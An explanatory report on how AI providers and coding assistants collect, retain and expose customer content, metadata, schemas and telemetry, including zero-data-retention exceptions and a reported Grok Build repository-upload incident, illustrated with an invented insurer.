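# What AI providers learn about their customers from logs, telemetry and incidental data

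## What a request to an AI service leaves behind

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly run on computers that their users don't own. A user sends text over the internet to the company that runs the model, called the provider, which computes a reply and sends it back. The user may be a person at a chat window, an employee on a company plan, or another piece of software that reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. In every case the provider receives the text, along with information about who sent it, when, and how long it was.

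Some of the data from a request disappears soon after the reply. Some stays for a month, and some until the customer deletes it. The provider's own software adds further records, such as counts and labels. These records affect how well a provider can catch people who use its models for fraud or hacking, what is exposed about the people and firms behind the requests and to whom, and how much power a provider gains over businesses that depend on its models by watching how they use them.

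### One bug fix, followed from the laptop

A developer at an insurance company types one sentence asking a coding assistant to fix a failing renewal-date test. The assistant, a program on the developer's laptop, sends that sentence to the model along with standing instructions from the assistant's maker and a list of actions it can perform, such as opening a file or running a command. The model's reply usually names one of those actions. The assistant carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

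One typed sentence can therefore produce many requests. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, one instruction led to 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 actions by the assistant. A few very long tasks raised those averages, and half of the instructions led to two actions or fewer. The median call carried about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier conversation and only 875 new ones. The developers were using the assistants for their own research, so usage in an insurance office, for example, may differ.

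For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye gave seven coding assistants the same tasks on a small game between July and September 2025 and decrypted their traffic. Most of them resent the entire history of instructions and results with every call, so requests from Zed, a code editor, grew from about 50 kilobytes to over 200. Junie, an assistant from JetBrains, added the full paths of recently viewed files, the contents of the open file and all the changes made in the session. GitHub Copilot included the code repository's name, owner and branch.

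Suppose the insurer's project also contains a configuration file with a database password. If the assistant opens the file while looking for the bug, the password becomes part of the conversation and is sent with later calls. Pye tested this more directly by asking each assistant to list the contents of a file that holds login keys for Amazon's cloud. Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. Claude Code, Junie and Cursor read the file after the user confirmed, and the 2025 versions of Codex and Zed read it without asking for confirmation.

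An assistant can also send files that have nothing to do with the task. In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab (2026) planted a fake password in a test project and found it, unredacted, in the traffic from Grok Build to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (also called SpaceXAI). As cereblab acknowledges in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, an assistant with a remote model has to send the code it works on, but Grok Build also made a separate upload. When told to reply "OK" and open no files, it still sent the whole repository and its change history to a storage account. From the captured upload, cereblab rebuilt a file that the assistant had never opened.

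The company soon switched the upload off, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was still unclear how many users the upload had affected, whether anyone had looked at the files, and how customers could check that their data had been deleted.

### The companies on the route

The number of companies that handle a request depends on the product. When a customer uses Claude Code through an ordinary Anthropic account, Anthropic both makes the assistant and runs the model. Cursor is a code editor from a separate company. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that Cursor assembles the final prompt on its own servers, so requests pass through them even when customers supply their own key for the model provider. Cursor also lists Amazon Web Services as seeing and storing code,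 and Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure as seeing it.

The insurer may also choose to send its requests through another company. Cloudflare's *Coding agents* describes a gateway that sits between the assistant and the provider and lets the customer view every request with its token count and response time. A router, which forwards each request to one of many companies hosting models, sits in the same position, and either service adds another place from which a prompt can leak.

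The company that developed a model is not always the one that receives the text. Customers can rent Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, and under an older version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic received usage data from Amazon but no customer content. Requests through Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, go to Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code. Whichever cloud runs the model, before Claude Code fetches a web page, it by default sends the site's name, but not the full address, to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist.

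Claude Code also stores transcripts on the user's laptop in plain text, for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Employers can collect their own usage records from the program.

### Seven kinds of record

Customer content is what the developer and their software send and what the model returns: the typed sentence, the source files, the test output and the repaired code. A database password included in that material is incidental data, which is information the provider receives without having asked for it. Incidental data can expose far more than one password. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys (which unlock remote computers), a password manager's database, documents and photos.

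Metadata describes a request or an account without repeating the content. It includes the time, length, model, network address and billing details. OpenAI calls it system data and also includes usage statistics, profiles of the customer's staff, support requests and the "structured output schema", a template that a customer uses to set the format of the model's answers. An insurer's template with fields for claim type and grounds for refusal would describe part of its business.

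Telemetry is data that the assistant itself sends to its maker about how it is running. One event that Pye captured from Claude Code recorded that a tool for listing files had finished in six milliseconds. It also included the operating system, terminal program, account, organisation and subscription type, but no code.

Derived data is data a company computes from customer content. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, might label the bug fix harmless or suspicious. If the developer lets Cursor index the project, it turns the code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that allow search by meaning. Cursor then discards the plain text but may keep the embeddings and file names.

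A provider also stores application state, which is content that a feature needs, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation that the developer can reopen later. Abuse-monitoring logs exist for the provider's benefit. OpenAI creates them by default for all API use to detect and investigate misuse, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

OpenAI opens its guide to these records with "Your data is your data," followed immediately by a promise about training. The promises behind that phrase mostly concern the top two rows of the table below, although the phrase suggests every row.

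| Record | Who can create or hold it | Does a promise about "your data" normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Every company the text passes through | Yes |
| Incidental data | The same companies | Yes, as customer content, usually without special handling |
| Metadata | Every company on the route | Mostly not |
| Telemetry | The assistant's maker and its error-reporting service | Mostly not; settings in the program control it |
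| Derived data | Assistant's maker, model provider | Often unclear; OpenAI classes classifier output as metadata |
| Application state | Assistant's maker, model provider | Against training, yes; against storage, only for some features |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Model provider or host | Against training, yes; against storage, only by special arrangement |

### Whose account, and whose contract

The same bug fix falls under different rules depending on how the developer signed in. On a consumer account (Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans), Anthropic trains new models on conversations, including work in Claude Code, if the user's privacy setting allows it. On a business plan or through the API, it trains on them only if the customer opts in. So a developer who fixes the insurer's bug through a personal subscription sends Anthropic the insurer's code under terms the insurer never agreed to.

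Business and API customers are covered by a commercial contract. Large customers may negotiate their own, usually called an enterprise agreement, with terms on price, security and storage. Others accept the provider's standard terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps its rights in what it sends, owns what the model returns, and can treat both as confidential information that Anthropic must protect. Anthropic may change the terms with 30 days' notice, and its liability for most claims is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

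European data protection law also applies, but only to personal data. It calls the party that decides why and how to use the data the controller, and a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf the processor. If the insurer's test file contains real policyholders' names, the insurer is the controller and the provider is its processor. With a consumer account, the provider is a controller. This distinction affects the developer as well. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its policy does not cover people who use Claude through an employer's account or another company's app, and refers them to that company's policy.

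A data processing addendum is the part of the contract that sets out this relationship. In the addendum that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2025) agrees to process data only on the customer's instructions, report breaches without undue delay, accept an audit at most once a year, and return or delete the data when the contract ends. OpenAI does not expect to receive sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data", as happens with the password in the configuration file. The addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data only, so the main agreement protects the insurer's pricing formula if the formula names nobody.

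Longer routes add sub-processors, which are firms that a processor hires. Zed's *Subprocessor List* includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for the models that Zed offers. If the developer enters the insurer's own API key for the same bug fix, those companies no longer act as Zed's sub-processors, and the insurer has to rely on its own contract with the model provider.

### Four promises that customers confuse

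A provider can promise not to disclose a customer's content, not to train on it, not to read it, or not to store it. It can keep any one of these promises while breaking the others.

AI providers' promises not to disclose customer information have exceptions. Anthropic may share a customer's confidential information with employees, agents and advisers who need it, and must disclose it when a law or court order requires. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to withhold records from a court. Anthropic promises to notify the customer before disclosing information under an order, unless the order expressly prohibits this, and OpenAI makes a similar commitment about law enforcement requests.

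A provider that promises not to train on customer data may still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, but it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. When cereblab turned off Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting, the program still uploaded the repository. An employee can also weaken the promise unintentionally. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years and may use to improve its products.

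A model has to process text to answer it, so a provider's promise not to read requests can only mean that people won't read them. OpenAI offers some customers an arrangement in which it stores their content in encrypted logs that staff don't review unless the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, staff may read what OpenAI's classifiers flag, and software examines the content under both arrangements.

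The promise not to store data would protect customers most, because a provider cannot later read, train on or hand over what it never kept. This usually means zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider keeps no customer content after answering, with some exceptions. OpenAI, for example, still retains an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material. The names of such settings can also mislead. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department, distinguishes Cursor's older Privacy Mode, which kept all code off Cursor's servers, from the current one, which allows some encrypted storage so that certain features can run.

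Anthropic makes the exception for specific models. Its *Service Specific Terms* let it designate a model as a Covered Model, then retain and safety-review everything customers send to that model and receive from it. Axios reported that Anthropic began keeping such data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, although several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements. The exception also applies to customers who have no contract with Anthropic. Zed requires zero retention from its model providers, but its *Privacy and Security* page exempts Covered Models. If the insurer's developer picks one of these models in Zed, Anthropic may keep both the bug fix and the password.

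## How long records are kept and what zero data retention excludes

How long a provider keeps a conversation depends mainly on the type of account that sent it. Providers usually keep conversations from consumer accounts longest. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes chats with its Gemini assistant after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, read a sample of the chats to improve Google's services and look for misuse. Google disconnects those chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the conversation.

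Users can avoid most of this by turning off the Keep Activity setting. Google then stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public.

Users on Anthropic's consumer plans can delete a chat at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it can keep them for up to five years.

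The rules differ when people use the same assistant at work. In the Gemini app for Workspace, its office suite for organisations, Google also keeps chats for 18 months by default, but the employer's administrator can change the period, and Google's reviewers don't read the chats without permission. Anthropic lets employers set the period for chats on its workplace plans. Some employers want long records for audits. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a Compliance API for this purpose, which keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions from staff laptops for six years unless the employer has set its own period or has zero data retention for those sessions.

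Providers usually keep records of API use for a shorter time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a limit of 30 days for prompts and responses, with exceptions for stored files, enforcement of its usage policy and legal duties. OpenAI's limit for abuse-monitoring logs is also 30 days.

Customers who rent a model from a cloud company generally come under that company's rules. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when a classifier flags suspicious activity, and it can keep them for up to 90 days. Microsoft likewise samples suspicious prompts and responses from the models it hosts itself on its Foundry service, including OpenAI's.

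The table gives the rules for customer content in late 2026, before any special arrangement.

| Account | Default retention | Who may read the records | What extends or widens retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Google: 18 months. Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Google: trained reviewers, including contractors | Google: human review, to three years. Anthropic: permission to train, to five years |
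| Workplace chat | Google's Gemini app: 18 months. Anthropic: the employer's setting | Google: nobody on its side without permission | The employer's administrator |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store content until deletion | OpenAI staff checking for misuse | Legal duties; preventing harm to OpenAI's services or other people |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | For Covered Models, a small group of approved reviewers | A safety flag, to two years; legal duties; stored files |
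| Google Cloud, standard online terms | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | "Advanced AI" models: all prompts and responses, up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, negotiated Master Agreement | No abuse log for most Google models | Nobody, for most Google models | "Advanced AI" models, as above |
| Microsoft Foundry, models hosted by Microsoft | Samples of suspicious content; no published number of days | Authorised Microsoft staff | Features that store content until the customer deletes it |

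The two companies give similar 30-day figures but differ in how much longer they can keep records. OpenAI may keep an abuse log longer when the law requires it, or when doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm, and its guide gives no maximum. Anthropic sets a maximum of two years for content that its safety systems flag.

Google tightened its cloud rules during 2026. In August, customers on its standard terms could still apply for an exemption from abuse logging. By November, Google had dropped the application form from its rules, so customers now need a Master Agreement, the kind of contract that large organisations negotiate, to get the exemption. Google had also added OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna to its "Advanced AI" list, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos. Google logs everything for models on this list, and both Google and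 the model's developer run software over the logs. Some developers can still approve individual projects for an exemption.

At Microsoft, software reviews prompts without storing them and saves a sample for human review only when it finds signs of abuse. After a manager approves access, a reviewer retrieves each record by its request number on a secured workstation. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft's privacy guide gives no number of days for keeping these samples. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum, puts the limit at 30 days, but a customer that needs a firm figure should get one in writing.

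Some records exist mainly for the customer's benefit. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, developers who created a Gemini API project on or after 26 October 2026 get a log of their requests and responses by default. Google keeps this log for up to 55 days, separately from its abuse logs, and the developer can shorten the period or turn logging off. Entries the developer copies into a dataset have no fixed expiry date.

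### OpenAI's API rules in detail

OpenAI can store the content of an API request twice under separate rules, once in an abuse-monitoring log for its own purposes and once as application state for the customer's use.

For a few features OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log, including audio transcription and the moderation service, which checks text for harmful content.

Application state depends on the endpoint, which is the web address for one function of the API. The table below lists OpenAI's main cases.

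| Endpoint or feature | Application state by default | Does zero data retention cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions (answers a prompt) | None, apart from one hour for audio replies | Yes |
| Responses (answers a prompt and can use tools) | At least 30 days | Yes, by turning the storage off |
| Embeddings | None | Yes |
| Conversations | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Files and vector stores (searchable document collections) | Until the customer deletes them | No |
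| Batches (large jobs that run later) and fine-tuning | Until the customer deletes them | No |
| Agents | Until the customer deletes them | No |

OpenAI keeps responses from the Responses endpoint for at least 30 days unless the developer sets a parameter called `store` to false. This is easy to miss because the Responses row of OpenAI's summary table lists application state as "None, see below for exceptions", and the first exception is the default setting. If the insurance developer's software sent the renewal-date bug to this endpoint without changing the setting, OpenAI would hold the exchange both in its abuse log and as a stored response.

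OpenAI removes an object created with the Assistants API from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it. If nobody deletes the object, OpenAI keeps it indefinitely.

OpenAI offers two settings that reduce this storage, and both require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse logs on every endpoint but doesn't change the features that store data. The stored response from the bug fix and any uploaded files would therefore remain for 30 days or more. This setting suits a company that wants saved conversations but doesn't want OpenAI's staff reading its prompts.

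Zero data retention (ZDR) removes content from the abuse logs, as Modified Abuse Monitoring does. It also treats `store` as false on Responses and Chat Completions, whatever the request specifies. A Modified Abuse Monitoring customer can get close to the same result for ordinary requests by always setting `store` to false on Responses, but every developer has to remember to do it.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular models, with advance written notice. One of two replacements then applies.

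Safety Retention lets staff read flagged content but does not change the retention of anything else. OpenAI can impose it only if reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity".

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", keeps encrypted logs that staff don't read. It can cover more content, because OpenAI stores a sample of other requests as well as the flagged ones. OpenAI states no severe-risk condition for this replacement, so it has more freedom to impose it. A customer whose contract or regulator forbids outside storage would have a problem even though nobody reads the logs.

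How often OpenAI uses these powers isn't public. The company has presented itself as the provider that will keep ZDR available. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted OpenAI's offer with the 30-day rule that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. But OpenAI has the right to withdraw ZDR from individual customers, so a firm that chooses OpenAI for ZDR is relying partly on OpenAI's future judgment.

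### What stays under zero data retention

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls zero data retention "a clear promise". The promise holds almost completely for plain text requests, but providers can retain a good deal of data from other requests.

The largest exception to zero data retention is for features that need storage to work. Customers with this setting can still save a conversation, upload a file or build a vector store, and OpenAI keeps that content until they delete it. They can encrypt it with their own key, but OpenAI still holds the encrypted copy.

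Anthropic has the same gap and openly describes using such a feature as "a choice to step outside your Legacy ZDR arrangement for that specific data". "Legacy ZDR" is its name for the standard zero data retention arrangement, now that it also offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep safety data in their own cloud storage. The features outside Legacy ZDR include the Files API, batch jobs (data kept for 29 days), and code execution, in which Claude runs programs on Anthropic's machines (data kept for up to 30 days).

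A developer may use a feature that ZDR doesn't cover without realising it, because for most such features the API doesn't block the request or warn the developer. For example, recent versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools use code execution to filter results, so ZDR doesn't cover them by default, though it does cover the older versions. One extra setting in the request brings the newer versions under ZDR.

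Anthropic's version of the API for US health data rejects requests that use an ineligible feature and returns an error naming the feature. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) get that protection only in a few cases, so they have to build their own checks or trust every developer to read the list of which features qualify.

Prompt caching keeps data for a shorter time. A model turns each prompt into a large set of numbers before it answers, and saving those numbers lets the provider skip that work when the next request starts with the same text. This helps coding assistants a great deal because their conversations are long and repeated. OpenAI may keep this derived data, encrypted, on the machine that processed the request for up to 24 hours, even for ZDR customers. Anthropic holds it in memory and deletes it when the cache expires.

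Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists caching among several things that customers must deal with themselves. Google caches prompts and responses in memory by default, and for some models it writes numbers derived from them to disk when memory is full. It deletes both within 24 hours. Customers can turn off only the disk storage or all caching, but they can't encrypt the data on disk with their own key.

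Google's other exceptions depend on which services a model uses to answer. If the model grounds its answer with Google Search, Google keeps the search queries and supporting context for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. If it uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompt, context and output for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage while using either feature. Google recommends another search product for customers who need zero data retention.

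Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover what third-party tools do with data. Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to databases and other software. OpenAI's ZDR setting still applies to OpenAI's own copy of such a request, but the company that runs the tool decides what happens to the data the model sends it.

Some exceptions concern suspected misuse. OpenAI's exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention, because US law requires companies to report apparent cases.

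Anthropic's exception for misuse is much broader. If its automated safety systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the prompts and responses for up to two years, even if the customer has a ZDR arrangement. The systems can also flag legitimate work by mistake. If the insurer's security team tested its own website for weaknesses, its questions might look like an attacker's, and Anthropic could then keep them for up to two years. OpenAI keeps flagged text from a ZDR customer out of its logs unless Safety Retention or Private Retention applies.

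Providers keep metadata in every case. OpenAI's ZDR rules cover only customer content, and to enforce its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. A provider can therefore still have a label such as "possible fraud" when it no longer has the conversation that led to it, and anyone who later questions the label can't use the provider's records to check it against the text.

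Providers also use the term ZDR for different arrangements. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may keep logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for customers with Master Agreements, because the data stays in that environment and Google has no right to have people review it. However, the customer's own encryption key does not protect the logs. Under Anthropic's Legacy ZDR, nothing should remain in storage after the response, apart from the exceptions above. A company comparing providers would therefore learn more by asking what data exists an hour after a request, and on whose machines, than by asking whether they offer ZDR.

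### Four calls from one customer

Suppose the insurer has OpenAI's ZDR setting and builds a claims assistant on the API. On one morning the assistant makes four calls.

First, the insurer asks the model whether a policy clause covers flood damage and gets a text answer. Second, it starts a saved conversation with a policyholder that can continue the next day. Third, it uploads a PDF of claims to OpenAI's Files endpoint. Fourth, it asks about a damaged car, and the model calls an outside valuation service through MCP to find out what the car was worth.

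| Call | What content remains | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response | Possibly encrypted cache data | The OpenAI machine that processed the request | Up to 24 hours |
| Stored conversation | The policyholder's messages and the replies | OpenAI's storage | Until the insurer deletes it |
| File upload | The whole PDF | OpenAI's storage | Until the insurer deletes it or an expiry date that it set passes |
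| External tool | Whatever the model sent to the valuation service, and possibly encrypted cache data | The valuation company's systems; the OpenAI machine | The valuation company's own policy; up to 24 hours |

All four calls also leave metadata and may leave classifier results.

Only the first call gives the insurer roughly what it expected from the name "zero data retention". The second and third leave full copies of personal data with no automatic deletion date, because the insurer asked for storage. The developer can easily fix this for the file by setting an `expires_after` value when uploading it, or by sending the PDF inside the request, where ZDR applies. The insurer could also keep the saved conversation in its own database and resend the earlier messages with each new question, which makes each request longer but leaves the only lasting copy with the insurer.

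The fourth call is the hardest to control. If the model sends the valuation company the car's registration number, the date of the accident and the policyholder's name, OpenAI can't delete the company's copy. The insurer would need its own contract with the valuation company.

With Anthropic's API, the outcome of the first and third calls would be much the same. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the stored conversation is Managed Agents, a service that keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. The fourth call would leave more data on record, because Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from ZDR and would keep data from the call under its standard policy, in addition to whatever the valuation company kept. The insurer could keep Anthropic from retaining this data by having its own software call the valuation service and pass Claude only the result, since Anthropic's ZDR covers tools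 that run on the customer's side.

On Google's cloud, data from even the first question could be held for up to 24 hours unless the insurer had already turned caching off. If the assistant used the Interactions API, Google would also save the exchange unless a developer set `store` to false.

### Getting approval, and what the customer takes on

Companies that want zero data retention (ZDR) from OpenAI or Anthropic must ask the provider's sales team, and the provider decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also requires customers to accept additional terms. Once it approves them, an administrator can choose ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for the whole organisation or for single projects. The project menu includes "None", which turns the protection off for that project, so a company-wide agreement doesn't guarantee that every team has it.

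Anthropic applies ZDR to one organisation at a time. If the insurer opens a second organisation for a new subsidiary, it has to request ZDR again, even under the same account. ZDR does not cover Anthropic's chat apps for consumers and workplaces, or prompts tested in its web console. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan needs separate approval. The API rejects ZDR customers' calls that come directly from a web browser, so a web application must route them through the company's own servers.

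A customer that wants one of Anthropic's Covered Models can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read the retained records by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a safety flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can also temporarily use the Fable models with ZDR, for internal business applications only, until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic can withdraw this option at any time.

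The cloud companies' rules on who can limit abuse logging favour large customers. Microsoft accepts applications to modify abuse monitoring only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for advanced models. Google exempts Master Agreement customers from most abuse logging without requiring an application. A national insurer would probably qualify under either policy, but a three-person company handling equally sensitive medical records might not.

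OpenAI stores content in a chosen region outside the United States only for customers it has approved for one of its retention controls. A German insurer that only wants its data to stay in Europe therefore has to go through the same approval process as one that wants OpenAI to keep nothing.

Customers can check their retention settings, but they have to trust that the provider's systems apply them. Anthropic shows the retention period in the account's privacy settings. On Microsoft's cloud, an approved customer can look for an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false", which appears only when storage for abuse monitoring is off.

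OpenAI makes customers approved for zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. If a policyholder uses the insurer's claims assistant to write scam emails, OpenAI's classifiers may still flag the request, but nobody at OpenAI can open the conversation to check whether the policyholder was writing a scam, joking, or asking about a scam they had received.

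Microsoft also warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, although it doesn't say by how much. Automated checks continue, and customers who aren't ready to answer an abuse notice risk an interruption in service. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

To answer such a notice, the insurer needs to know which user sent which prompt. The provider has no copy of the prompts, so the insurer has to keep its own and decide who may read them and when to delete them. ZDR therefore often moves the sensitive record from the provider to the customer. That may be the right place, since the insurer already holds its policyholders' files. But a customer that keeps no logs would struggle to contest a wrong accusation or find the person responsible for a real violation.

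Copies can also build up where nobody planned them. Claude Code keeps transcripts on each developer's laptop, and an agreement about Anthropic's servers doesn't delete them. In the bug-fix example, the database password could be gone from Anthropic's systems within moments and still be in a transcript on the laptop a month later.

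## What metadata and client telemetry reveal

Even under zero data retention, a provider can keep a record of which account sent each request, when it was sent, which model was used, and the request's length and price. OpenAI classifies most of these records as system data, which it defines as account data, metadata and usage data "that do not contain Customer Content". System data includes analytics, usage statistics, billing information and the schemas that specify the format of the model's answers.

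The definition sets no time limit, and OpenAI's regional storage doesn't apply to system data. If a German insurer pays OpenAI's 10% surcharge on newer models to keep its prompts in Europe, OpenAI may still process and store its usage records elsewhere.

### One company's September

Suppose the insurer is in London and OpenAI keeps none of its prompts. The table shows an invented month, but the kinds of record in it are ordinary. For example, OpenAI's *Governance* guide for its Codex assistant lists daily users, sessions and messages per person, and daily totals of conversations and credits, all of which the customer's administrators can also see.

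| Record | What it showed in September | Likely inference | What could make the inference wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff profiles and daily users | 62 people signed in, about 40 on a normal weekday | Headcount on the tool, with names | Contractors have accounts too; several people may share one |
| Times of requests | Most people start after 08:30, but 11 start at 04:30 | A second team in India, where it is 09:00 | Scheduled jobs, or early risers |
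| Project names | "renewals", "claims-triage" and, from 2 September, "pet-quote" | The insurer is building pet insurance | An experiment that it will drop |
| Support requests and traffic | Staff ask for a higher request limit from the 22nd; "pet-quote" then runs day and night | Pet insurance went on sale on the 22nd | A load test |
| Billing | $38,000, up from $21,000 in August, mostly for "claims-triage" | The monthly budget, and which department drives it | A one-off job on old files |
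| Failed requests | In a 90-minute outage "claims-triage" retried constantly, then returned at full volume | The insurer has no backup model for claims | Staff may have handled urgent claims by hand |

Each of these rows is weak evidence alone, but together they are much stronger, since the project name suggests what the product is and the support request gives its launch date, perhaps weeks before the public hears of the product. OpenAI would still not know what the policy costs or whether the quoting software works well.

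Request volume is the easiest field to misread. Coding assistants make many calls for each typed instruction, so a jump in requests may mean a longer task, a new version of the assistant or more staff. Messages per person are a better measure of human effort.

Someone at the provider would have to do this analysis, and nothing in the example shows that anyone does it for commercial purposes. Providers do use such patterns to find misuse, including rival labs copying their models.

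### What a schema gives away

A schema names the fields that the model must fill in, and the customer's software sends it with the request. Suppose the insurer is also planning life cover for people with HIV, and its quoting tool uses this one:

```json
{
  "name": "hiv_life_cover_quote",
  "properties": {
    "viral_load_undetectable": { "type": "boolean" },
    "treatment_start_year":    { "type": "integer" },
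    "premium_loading":         { "enum": ["none", "50%", "120%", "decline"] },
    "launch_city":             { "enum": ["London", "Manchester"] }
  }
}
```

A boolean is a yes-or-no answer, and an enum is a list of the values the model may choose from. The schema holds no applicant's data, but anyone who read it would learn that the product exists, which medical facts decide the price, how much extra the insurer charges and where it will launch. Because OpenAI classes schemas as system data, its promise to keep no customer content doesn't cover them.

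The risk to an individual depends on what else the insurer sends. If its app attaches a customer number to each request, a record that pairs the number with this schema suggests that the customer has HIV, even after OpenAI has discarded the answers. Some programs build a new schema for every request. A developer who wants the model to pick the right policyholder might list five real names as the allowed values, putting those names in the schema. OpenAI's definition excludes customer content but includes schemas, so it doesn't settle how the company would treat the names.

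The insurer can avoid most of this with little effort by naming the fields `a`, `b` and `c`, using codes for the allowed values, and explaining in the prompt what each one means, since zero data retention does cover the prompt. This makes the code harder to read, and the insurer would need to check that the model still fills in the fields as accurately.

### What coding assistants report to their makers

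A coding assistant also sends reports from the developer's own machine. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked Claude Code's reports against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026. The usage metrics cover speed, reliability and patterns of use, and never include code, prompts or file paths. The error reports contain messages from the program's own failures, after the program removes file paths, email addresses and text that looks like a known type of secret. Claude Code sends error reports only for people signed in on personal plans, so the insurer's developer would generate them on a personal subscription but not on the company's.

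Feedback can include far more data, because a user who runs the `/feedback` command chooses whether to send the current session or everything from the project in the last 24 hours or seven days. A developer reporting a fault could therefore send Anthropic a week of sessions containing the insurer's code. Claude Code also asks users to rate sessions. It sends only the rating unless the user agrees to a follow-up request, in which case it also uploads the transcript and the raw session log, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Before uploading, the program redacts API keys and tokens that match known patterns, but an ordinary database password may not match any of them.

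Under zero data retention, Anthropic blocks feedback submissions but still collects account emails and usage statistics for its analytics. For workplace plans, these analytics normally include a dashboard with a leaderboard of users.

By default, Codex sends OpenAI what the company calls anonymous usage and health data. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists dozens of these metrics, including the tokens used in each turn, the number of turns in a conversation, whether the user approved an action, and any feature the user has switched from its default. When Codex runs a command, the metric records the type of tool but not the command.

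However, some metrics include the names of skills (reusable instructions), hooks (scripts that run at set moments) and connectors to outside services. If Codex sends a team's own names unchanged, OpenAI would learn something about the project from a skill called "pet-quote-pricing". Metrics described as "anonymous" because they don't identify people can still make a project recognisable.

Codex sends feedback only when the user runs the `/feedback` command and confirms, according to OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (2026). The user can choose to attach the session's recent logs, up to about four megabytes.

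Both assistants can also send detailed logs to a server that the employer runs, which their documentation also calls telemetry. Anthropic and OpenAI leave this export off by default. In Claude Code, these logs never go to Anthropic, but they identify staff by email address, and an employer can set them to include full prompts. Turning this export off does not stop the separate metrics that go to the assistant's maker.

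Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says that on business plans for the Copilot assistant, GitHub keeps no prompts or suggestions from chat and code completion in the editor, but keeps "user engagement data" for two years. That is long enough to show whether a customer's software team is growing, shrinking or losing interest in Copilot. GitHub's activity report for administrators covers a rolling 90 days and lists each user's last activity, with the editor and version or the feature used. In 2021, the fields that GitHub listed for Copilot also included pseudonymous identifiers for the machine and session, and a location down to the city.

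With Privacy Mode on, Cursor and the model companies may still run risk classifiers on what a developer sends, which can produce labels about the code even when nobody stores the code itself.

| What the assistant's maker receives | Setting that limits it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: usage metrics | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code: error reports | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` |
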